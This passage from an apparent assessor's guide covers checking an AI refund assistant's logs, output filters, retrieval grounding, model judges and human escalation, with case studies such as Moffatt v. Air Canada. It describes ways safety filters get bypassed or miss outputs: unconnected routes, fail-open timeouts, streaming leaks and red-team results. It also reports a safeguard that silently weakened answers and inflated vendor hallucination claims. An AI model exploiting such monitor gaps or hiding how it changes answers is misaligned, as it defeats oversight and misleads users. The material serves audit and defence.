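A deployer that advertises "complete and tamper-proof logs" makes two claims that need different evidence. "Tamper-proof" is too strong, because a hash chain reveals changes but does not prevent them.

### Deletion and privacy

Customers put names, addresses and sometimes health details into chats, and data protection law can require a company to delete them. Deleting an entry from an ordinary hash chain breaks it. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the text of each entry and computing the chain from a hash of the text and the decision taken, not from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The chain still verifies, and the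 log still shows that each decision was made and what its outcome was. Someone could recover a short, predictable text, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility. Adding a random value to the text before hashing, and deleting that value along with the text, prevents this.

A deployer could also use redaction to remove embarrassing conversations. To check for this, the assessor can count the redacted entries and compare a few with the retention schedule or a customer's deletion request. A deployer that erases text after 30 days cannot supply a sample from six months ago, but the assessor can draw a small sample every month instead. Zhao recommends that outside records contain only the fields needed to decide the question. A payment record, for instance, needs the order number and the amount but not the conversation.

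### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, and systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A retailer's refund assistant would probably fall outside both groups.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system once it is on the market, and to monitoring by the deployer. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced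 a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires a system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override both requirements. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds an assistant on a rented model can therefore be both provider and deployer.

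None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The logging and retention duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged.

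It also kept a large exception for systems already in use before the relevant date. These come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For some products, the European Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where other safety laws give equivalent protection.

Once the duties apply, an underwriter can expect the deployer of a newly launched high-risk system to have logs to inspect, but will still have to test whether they are complete. Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording without specifying which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. Technical standards may supply some of this detail. In September 2026, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1,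 was awaiting approval.

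## Checking output filters

A complete log shows whether the filter blocked or passed each reply, so an assessor can count the blocked ones. Bad replies that the filter passed are much harder to count, because the log marks them the same way as good ones.

### How a filter decides

An output filter scores each reply with a rule, such as a pattern that matches card numbers, or with a classifier, a model trained to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. If the score is above a set threshold, the filter blocks the reply or rewrites it, for instance by masking the card number. Otherwise, the reply passes. If a classifier gives the refund assistant's reply "I've made an exception for you" a score of 0.7, the filter blocks it at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8. A lower threshold catches more bad replies but also blocks more good ones.

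Some filters score in two stages to save money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a scorer that needs very little compute checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier. An assessor who tested only the larger classifier would miss anything the first scorer failed to pass on.

Their classifier also reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers had learned to get coded answers in which dangerous chemicals were renamed as food flavourings. The refund assistant has a simpler version of this problem. "Yes, that's fine" is harmless as a reply to a question about gift wrapping but expensive as a reply to a request to return worn shoes. A filter that checks only the reply cannot distinguish the two cases.

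### Streaming, timeouts and missing verdicts

Chat assistants often show a reply while the model is still writing it, before a filter can read the whole text. The Amazon Web Services page *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back each chunk of text until the filter has scanned it. With the alternative, asynchronous filtering, the user sees text before the check is complete. Microsoft advises customers to choose asynchronous filtering only if their application can remove text that is already on the screen. Removal would not help the retailer much if the customer had already taken a screenshot of a promised refund. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* labels its equivalent of asynchronous filtering "less safe".

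A filter can correctly flag a reply but stop it too late. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier Anthropic filter that scores the reply after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold. An implementation error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the filter had flagged the text. An assessor therefore has to check both what the filter flags and what the user receives.

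A filter that runs as a separate service can also be slow or unavailable. A system that then withholds the reply "fails closed", and one that sends the reply unchecked "fails open". Failing open keeps the chat working, but replies may go unfiltered when traffic is heaviest. A customer on Microsoft Tech Community, a user forum, reported that a filter's result field always contained an error.

Sometimes the filter responds but gives no verdict. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models, which are built to filter the inputs and outputs of other models. Two of them sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, in 13.6 and 11.1 per cent of their responses. The deployer's software then has to handle text that contains neither "safe" nor "unsafe". The assessor can search the log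 for missing or failed verdicts and see what the user received in those cases. In a test copy of the system, the assessor can also deliberately delay the filter past its time limit.

### Error rates and base rates

Three figures describe how well a filter works:

- The false negative rate is the share of bad outputs that the filter passes. The rest is the detection rate, also called recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that it blocks.
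- Precision is the share of blocked outputs that were in fact bad.

Suppose the fictional retailer replaces its weak filter with a better one on every route. Of the assistant's 200,000 conversations a month, 1,000 produce a bad output. The new filter catches 90 per cent of those and blocks 1 per cent of the good ones:

Catches: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

Misses: 1,000 − 900 = 100

Wrong blocks: 0.01 × 199,000 = 1,990

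Precision: 900 / (900 + 1,990) ≈ 31%

The filter wrongly blocks only one good reply in a hundred, but more than two-thirds of the replies it blocked were fine because good replies are so much more common than bad ones. If only 100 replies a month were bad, the filter's precision would fall to about 4 per cent at the same threshold.

A vendor that tests this filter on equal numbers of good and bad outputs would measure 99 per cent precision. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports 73 per cent precision and 69 per cent recall for a filter on a deliberately difficult test set, and warns against reading such figures as rates for live traffic. It also recommends reporting precision and recall separately, because a wrong block and a miss have different consequences. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because a filter that never blocked anything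 would be right 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 99.0 per cent for the retailer's filter.

An underwriter should also care about wrong blocks, because 1,990 annoyed customers a month give the retailer a good reason to raise the threshold after the policy starts. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models in a local language setting, draws on field experience in which false positives made the service substantially worse for users and raised maintenance costs.

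### A route without the filter

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the traffic goes through a route that nobody connected to the filter, and that bad outputs are equally common there:

Bad outputs that never reach the filter: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

Bad outputs that the filter misses: 0.10 × 950 = 95

Total misses: 50 + 95 = 145

A gap in 5 per cent of the traffic raises misses by 45 per cent. To get back to 100 misses without closing the gap, the filter would have to catch about 95 per cent on the other routes, which means halving its false negative rate. Closing the gap may take a developer an afternoon. The better the filter is, the larger the proportional rise in misses from a missing route.

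None of this would show in the filter's own statistics, because it would still catch 90 per cent of the bad outputs it checks, with a precision of 31 per cent.

### The assessor's procedure

1. Read the configuration. For Amazon's filter, AWS lists fields for the filter's identifier, its version and how it handles streaming. The assessor also needs the threshold, the time limit and the action taken on a flagged reply. In agentgateway, a program that routes traffic between applications and models, an "audit" setting records the verdict and forwards the text unchanged. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a plug-in that checks only inputs unless someone changes a setting, so a deployer could install it and sincerely believe that it had an output filter.

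2. Trace every route from the model to a user or another system. The retailer's routes include the web chat, the phone app, the Spanish version and any emails the model drafts. The provider's usage report and the list of access keys help to find routes that nobody mentioned. Some gaps are deliberate. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* suggests that coding tools scan less often, or scan only high-risk content.

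3. Run a labelled test set that the deployer has not seen. Two people should label each reply separately, using the retailer's own refund policy. The assessor then feeds the replies directly to the filter in a test copy, because the model would refuse to write many of them. With 300 bad replies, a measured detection rate of 90 per cent means a true rate of about 86 to 93 per cent for replies of that kind. With 1,000 good replies, ten wrong blocks mean a false positive rate of about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent.

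4. Repeat the test in every language that customers use. The forum customer whose filter returned errors also found that it missed a Cantonese term for cutting one's wrists.

5. Test tool calls separately. A filter that reads only the text sent to customers never sees the refund assistant's payment instruction, so it may block the message "Your refund is on its way" after the money has left. A fixed rule that compares the order date and amount with the policy is a better safeguard here than a classifier. It is also easier to verify, by reading it and trying a return on day 30 and another on day 31.

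6. Plant a few bad cases on every route and check what the customer receives and what the payment company records. This confirms that the live system acts on the verdicts.

7. Re-score a sample of the replies that passed. Running the same filter on them again shows whether the logged verdicts are genuine. Finding the misses takes a different scorer.

The last step is the hardest because misses are rare among passed replies. In the example, the filter passes 197,110 replies a month, of which 100 are bad. A random sample of 300 would have about an 86 per cent chance of containing none. The assessor can instead run a second filter from another vendor on all the passed replies. If it also has a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false positive rate, it flags about 2,060 replies, 90 of them bad. Reading 300 of the flagged replies would turn up about 13 misses.

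This gives a minimum, since both filters may miss the same outputs. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of two separate classifiers were more alike than those of a classifier and a scorer that uses the guarded model's internal values. A deployer that rents its model usually cannot add such a scorer, so the assessor should at least choose a second filter with a different design.

Precision is much easier to check. A random sample of 300 of the 2,890 blocked replies should contain about 93 that were really bad, which gives the precision to within about five percentage points. A deployer that quotes only its precision has chosen the figure that is easier to measure, and that figure does not measure how many bad replies the filter missed.

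Planted cases reveal a filter's action only if the system makes it visible. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one safeguard weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users, according to Fortune (2026). A user could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could produce. After criticism, Anthropic made the safeguard visible. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the company explained that visible safeguards can be probed and so take longer to make robust. That is a fair reason to hide a filter's workings from the public, but not from an assessor, who should ask for a log entry each time a filter changes an answer.

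### What published tests have found

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed measurements of any filter, but they cover only filters meant to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues ran 5,681 attempts to get around the safeguards, using techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. The model blocked over 95 per cent of them with the classifiers and 14 per cent without them. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

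Sharma and colleagues also had people attack a filter for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but that filter was an earlier prototype that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. The low refusal rate belongs to the later system, so quoting it together with the hours of attack would overstate the evidence for either one.

The successor that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05 per cent of live queries in a one-month trial. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. This result can't be treated as a false negative rate, because many of the attempts may have been clumsy. A fixed set of attempts is also weak evidence of how the system would perform against attackers who adapt.

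Developers choose the threshold behind such figures. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. After Amazon researchers found a way around them, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It gave no rate for the additional wrong blocks, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a stricter one.

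Independent comparisons cover filters that a deployer could buy or download. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested three unnamed cloud platforms before March 2025, using the same underlying model and setting every filter to its strictest level. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. The model refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts, which left only 14 cases for the output filters to catch. The three platforms' filters caught 9, 13 and 8 of them. With so few cases, a filter that caught 9 of 14 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35 to 87 per cent. Counting the model's refusals as successes would have given all three platforms a success rate of at least 95 per cent.

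Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, avoided this problem by giving filters ready-made replies. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, using 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless exchanges to test output filtering. The best five systems on that set detected 94.3 to 96.1 per cent of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flagged 0 to 6.9 per cent of the harmless ones. The system with the highest detection rate also had the highest false-positive rate of the five. On the retailer's traffic, its rates would mean about 13,700 wrong blocks a month and a precision below 7 per cent.

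If a filter wrongly blocks none of 300 harmless exchanges, the upper bound on its false positive rate is still about 1 per cent, which for the retailer again means up to 1,990 wrong blocks. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline content, so live traffic would probably be harder to filter correctly.

Specialised filters did much worse in an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that some filters on the market caught almost nothing when a user asked a harmful question directly, and that general-purpose models did much better. By 2026 the best specialised filters matched the best general models at spotting harmful content, so even a year-old comparison may be a poor guide to what to buy.

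An outsider could repeat some of these measurements:

| Measurement | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues: 33 systems | Largely. The code is public and researchers can request the data |
| Young: ten guard models on public prompts | Yes. The models and prompts are public |
| Young: the same models on 145 new prompts | No. Young withheld the detailed attack templates |
| Unit 42: three cloud platforms | No, because the platforms are anonymous, but anyone can run a similar test on a named platform |
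| Sharma and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues | No. The classifiers, the traffic and the attack data are private |

Waibl and colleagues could not include Anthropic's classifiers because the company does not offer them as a separate product. Outside checks have needed special access that an underwriter can't expect. Anthropic had American and British government institutes test several versions of the classifiers before deployment.

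### Why a vendor's score does not carry over

Scores for Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, vary widely between tests. Waibl and colleagues found that it detected 94.9 per cent of harmful requests. In Young's tests, it was right on 91.0 per cent of the public prompts but only 33.8 per cent of the 145 new ones. Young suspects that some guard models saw the public prompts, or similar ones, during training.

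Another explanation is that the model's classifications reflect a different definition of harm from Young's. One of the new prompts is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a filter that lets it through is arguably right. Young's new set is also small and entirely in English. Whichever explanation is right, a deployer with its own definition of a bad output should not rely on someone else's score.

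Detection rates also vary by subject. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen et al., 2025) tested 19 guard models on rule violations from eight fields. Amazon's filter detected about 80 per cent of the violations in cybersecurity, 53 per cent in finance and 33 per cent in law. Microsoft's detected none of those in finance. A filter built to catch violence and hate speech can miss insider trading while working as designed. It would probably also miss a promise of a refund that breaks a shop's returns policy, though none of these benchmarks tested for that.

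A filter's settings can change its score on the same test. Qwen3Guard detected 95.8 per cent of harmful replies in strict mode and would have detected 88.8 per cent in loose mode. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) documents that updating the guarded model can also shift the error rates of some filters with fixed thresholds.

A test set can favour one product by accident. In the first run by Waibl and colleagues, a small Mistral model detected about 97 per cent of the harmful requests, well ahead of the other systems. Another Mistral model had written about a third of those requests. After a different model paraphrased that third, the small model's overall score fell to 94 per cent, while the other systems' scores hardly moved. An assessor who uses an LLM to write test replies should therefore choose one unrelated to the filter.

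Microsoft tells customers to test for themselves that its filter works for their application. An underwriter can ask for the results, along with the test set, the threshold, and the false positive and false negative rates.

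## Checking that answers rest on retrieved documents

A filter can pass a polite, harmless reply that misstates a company's returns policy. To prevent such replies, deployers have the model answer from retrieved documents. An assessor can often test this safeguard more directly than a filter, by comparing the answer with the document it should be based on. But "grounded" covers several claims, and each needs its own test.

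### From document to answer

The usual name for the technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the fictional refund assistant it works as follows:

1. Software splits the 400 policy pages into passages of perhaps 200 words.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, which the software stores in an index.
3. A customer asks, "Can I send back shoes I've worn once?" The embedding model turns the question into numbers too, and the software finds the five passages with the closest lists. Some systems also search by keyword.
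4. The software inserts those passages into the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer only from them.
5. The model writes an answer.
6. The model or a separate program adds a citation to the policy page.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) points out that errors can enter at every step. Splitting the document into passages may separate the 30-day rule from the exception for worn shoes. The search may return a page about shoe sizes. The model may ignore the passages and answer from what it learned in training.

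### The four claims and how to test them

A deployer that calls its answers grounded is claiming that the search found the right passage, the answer follows from that passage, the citation points to it, and the document is correct and current.

To test the search, the assessor can write 200 questions and have two people note which passages answer each one before anyone runs the questions. The assessor can then check the log of retrieved passages to see how often the search found the right ones. The questions should use customers' words, since a search that works for "footwear showing signs of use" may fail for "shoes I wore to one wedding". Some questions should have no answer in the documents, to test whether the assistant admits it. The assistant's answers still need a separate check, because *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) found that better search does not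 always improve them.

Checking whether an answer follows from the retrieved passages is different from checking whether it is true. In tests of *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, models with no documents answered 34 to 41 per cent of the questions correctly. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the assistant used the documents. The assessor can learn more by changing the return period in a test copy of the policy from 30 days to 23 and asking again. If the assistant still answers 30, either the model is relying on its training or an old copy of the policy is still in the index.

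*LatentAudit* (2026) uses a wider range of substitutions: contradictory text, text on a similar topic from the wrong source, and text that covers only part of the answer. For the last two, the refund assistant should reply that the policy pages do not settle the question.

Testing a citation requires opening the linked page and reading it, because a program that only checks whether links work would not catch a working link to the wrong policy.

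None of these tests will detect an outdated policy, because an assistant that accurately repeats last year's rules passes them all. The assessor should get the approved text from whoever is responsible for the refund policy, not from the AI team, and compare it with the passages in the index. The assessor should also search the index for two versions of the same rule. The result holds only until someone edits the documents.

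### The Stanford study of legal research tools

By early 2024, sellers of AI tools for lawyers were making strong claims about retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". "Hallucination" usually means false information that a model presents as fact, but the sellers used the word inconsistently.

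Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested three products from these companies with 202 questions: 80 on general legal research, 70 whose answers depended on the place or date, 30 on simple facts, and 22 that contained a false premise. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that nobody could accuse them of choosing the ones the tools got wrong. Between March and May 2024, they pasted each question into the products, then graded the answers by hand.

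An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its key claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents, but the sellers had clearly overstated their claims. Ask Practical Law AI looks better in the last column than it should because it so often gave no usable answer. Hallucinations made up nearly half of its answers that were either accurate or hallucinated.

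Many errors were hard to spot. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as good law and linked to the case that had overturned that rule. The link was real, so the answer was "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's narrow sense. In another answer, the cited case was still valid but described an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had since abandoned. Checking that a document is current may therefore require reading it as well as looking at its date.

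The causes differed between products. Poor search contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of Westlaw's. These are only likely explanations, because the tools listed the documents they retrieved but not the exact passages the model received. An assessor with a complete log could be more certain.

The rates are now out of date, because LexisNexis released a new version soon after the tests. They were also not estimates of the error rate in lawyers' everyday use, because the questions were deliberately hard. The study does establish that outsiders can refute a marketing claim with ordinary accounts and a couple of hundred questions, provided they can get the accounts. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out.

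### A model as judge

Grading by hand is slow, so many companies have a second model do it. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) describes a common method. The judge model splits an answer into separate statements and checks whether the retrieved text supports each one. The "faithfulness" score is the share of statements that the text supports.

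An assessor needs to know what such a score counts. If each answer contains five statements, and each statement independently has a 90 per cent chance of being supported, only 59 per cent of answers (0.9⁵) will be fully supported. Some tools count only contradictions. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), systems with retrieval scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness, while a system that received no documents scored 0.978 because there was nothing for its answers to contradict.

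Scoring only what an answer contains also rewards saying little. "You can return shoes within 30 days" is fully supported by a retailer's policy that accepts only unworn shoes, but it misleads a customer whose shoes are worn. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) therefore also scores omissions by comparing each answer with a complete list of the relevant facts.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

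Like a filter, a judge makes errors in both directions. Sensitivity is another name for its detection rate, here the share of unsupported answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of supported answers that it passes. The answers it flags are a mixture of the two kinds:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for model judges:

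true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge reads all 200,000 of the refund assistant's monthly conversations and flags 8 per cent of them, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent:

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

The judge flagged 16,000 conversations a month, or 8 per cent. Of these, 6,400 were real failures and 9,600 were false alarms. The judge missed another 1,600 failures, so the true total was 8,000, half the number flagged. A deployer that reported the raw 8 per cent would make its system look worse than it is. With a weaker judge, the raw figure could just as easily make the system look better than it is.

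The two error rates come from conversations that people have labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose they label 100 answers as unsupported and 400 as supported. If the judge flags 80 of the 100 and passes 380 of the 400, its sensitivity is 80 per cent and its specificity is 95 per cent. The labelled set can contain a much higher share of failures than live traffic, because the formula uses only how often the judge is right about each kind of answer. This is useful because 500 conversations drawn at random from live traffic would contain only about 20 failures.

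But if the assessor collects the extra failures from those the judge flagged, the judge will appear to catch everything. Customer complaints and staff corrections are better sources. Swapping documents can create more failures, but these artificial ones may be easier to detect than real ones.

Two people should label each answer separately because the formula treats their labels as the truth. In the Stanford study, a second person who worked only from the written criteria agreed with the original label on 41 of 48 answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. Magesh and colleagues reasonably consider this substantial agreement, but disagreement on one answer in seven is large compared with a failure rate of 4 per cent. If only one person labelled the answers, nobody would see the disagreements. Lee and colleagues assume that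 the people labelling agree or settle their differences by a rule fixed in advance, such as asking a third person.

When failures are rare, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the true specificity were 93 per cent instead of 95, the same 8 per cent flag rate would imply a failure rate of 1.4 per cent. At 97 per cent specificity, it would imply 6.5 per cent. With 500 labelled answers, Lee and colleagues' method for calculating uncertainty gives a range of roughly 1 to 7 per cent for the true failure rate, or 2,000 to 14,000 conversations.

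If two people read 500 random conversations and ignored the judge, they would get a narrower range, about 2.5 to 6 per cent. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better, and none gave more precise estimates than the same number of human labels used directly. Judges improve precision most when about half the answers are bad, and a refund assistant's failure rate is hopefully lower than that. For an assessor, a judge is probably more useful for finding failures, since a random 500 of the conversations it flagged would contain about 200 real failures.

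The correction can also fail. It divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge that does no better than chance. When this denominator is small, minor errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that the denominator also depends on which model's answers the judge is grading. For one judge on biology questions, it was 0.38 with one model's answers and 0.09 with another's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models could make the worse model appear better. A deployer that changes its model therefore needs new labels, even if it keeps the same judge.

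Some researchers already report how accurate their model judge is and how they correct for its errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to measure a judge's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94), then used those rates to correct the judge's results on 65,704 pairs. It states the assumption that both rates stay the same across all of those pairs. An underwriter who receives a "hallucination rate" from a model judge should ask for the same figures.

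### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent test of grounding is part of a set of benchmarks from Google. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's December 2025 version, in which models answer questions about a document of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer fails if any claim that needs support lacks it, or if the answer is too vague to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 per cent, GPT-5 69.6, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0 and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1. Newer models have since replaced these.

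It would be wrong to conclude that the best model strayed from the document in a quarter of its answers. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, did the judging, and Cheng and colleagues compared their verdicts with 320 human ratings. The published results imply these counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
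| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

On average, the judges flagged 22 per cent of the good answers. If the same error rates applied to the benchmark, a model that never departed from the document would score about 78 per cent, so much of the gap between a model's score and 100 per cent may come from the judges' errors. The benchmark also supplies the right document, so it tests only whether the answer follows from that document, not whether a search would have found it.

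*MuninAI* tested a system that does its own searching. Its software reduced the share of answers without a single supported claim from 38 to 3 per cent with one Qwen model, and from 27 to 7 per cent with another. Yet only 20 per cent of the first model's answers and 12 per cent of the second's had support for every claim. These figures are low partly because the judge gave no credit for a claim that needed two passages together to support it. An earlier run gave distorted results because the log left out some of the retrieved passages. An assessor who scores answers against an incomplete log would likewise count facts from the missing passages as invented.

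Omissions are still common in newer models. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* gives a combined score that reaches 1 only if an answer includes every relevant fact and nothing false. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.805 and Grok 4.3 scored 0.858. Small models trained for the task reached about 0.98, so the most capable general model may not be the best grounded one for a narrow task.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

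*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced bereavement fares. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel.

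Moffatt bought two flights and applied within days, but Air Canada refused the application. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

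Checking only that the link worked would have missed the contradiction, but reading the linked page would have exposed it in a few minutes. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision doesn't show whether a search failed, a model failed to use its source, or an employee wrote the reply years earlier. An outside assessor could report the fault without knowing the cause, but would need to know it to recommend a repair.

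The sum was small, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to every customer who asks. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and told Moffatt the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. An assessor could have checked whether the update worked by asking the chatbot the same question again.

### Pieces Technologies

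Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found its figures "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. The press release did not give a corrected rate.

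Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement imposed no financial penalty. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), for five years Pieces must disclose what any advertised accuracy figure means and how the company calculated it, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim.

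It would have been hard to confirm the advertised rate. By the rule for clean samples, someone would have had to read 300,000 summaries and find no severe error. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. Pieces Technologies had made a stronger claim when it announced its first million summaries. Its chief executive said the company was on track for less than one severe error per million. Even if experts had read all million summaries and found no severe errors, the upper bound would have been three per million.

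Refuting the claim would have taken much less work. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 summaries has a 1 per cent chance of containing a severe error, so finding one would have cast serious doubt on the figure. If the sample had contained none, the assessor could have reported only that the rate was below 0.3 per cent, a limit 300 times the advertised rate. In a more recent hospital study, none of 100 AI-written summaries with detailed safety feedback seemed likely to cause severe harm, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). That is encouraging, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate as high as 3 per cent.

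The quickest check would have been to ask how many summaries people had read, who chose them, and what counted as "severe". If Pieces had counted only the errors that clinicians reported, its rate would have left out every error that nobody noticed. An underwriter could put the same questions on an application form and ask for the labelled sample behind the answers.

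## Checking that hard cases reach a person who can act

When the policy pages don't settle a customer's question, the refund assistant should pass the case to a member of staff. Deployers often call this keeping a "human in the loop". The person can make a difference only if several steps happen in sequence. If any step fails, the assistant's decision stands or the customer gets no answer.

### Five steps, each with its own test

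| Step | How it can fail | Record or test |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires | The assistant treats a hard case as routine | Planted hard cases on every route |
| The case enters a queue | The handover fails, or the case lands in a mailbox that nobody watches | Match each escalation in the log with a case number in the staff's own system |
| Someone opens it in time | The case waits too long, or the software approves it when the time runs out | Times of arrival, first opening and decision, and the rule for expired cases |
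| That person has the information and authority to change the outcome | The reviewer sees only the assistant's summary, or can comment but not refuse | Watch a reviewer at work, read the account's permissions, and have a reviewer reverse a planted case |
| The change takes effect | The assistant has already paid | The payment company's record and the message the customer received |

The second and third tests depend on logs whose completeness the assessor has already checked.

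Losses accumulate from step to step. Take the hard cases that the assistant would get wrong if left alone. Suppose the trigger catches 70 per cent of them, all of those reach the queue, staff open 90 per cent of them in time, reviewers correct 60 per cent of the ones they open, and 98 per cent of the corrections take effect:

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.98 ≈ 0.37

People would then correct only 37 per cent of these cases. Perfecting the last step would add less than one percentage point, while raising the reviewers' catch rate to 90 per cent would add about 19 points.

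### Testing the trigger

A trigger can be a fixed rule, such as sending every refund above 150 dollars to staff, or the model's judgement that a case is unusual. An assessor can read a fixed rule and test it with amounts above and below the limit. To test the model's judgement, the assessor has to plant cases, such as a parcel that arrived damaged on day 31 or a customer who mentions a lawyer. The retailer's written policy should make clear that each planted case should go to a person.

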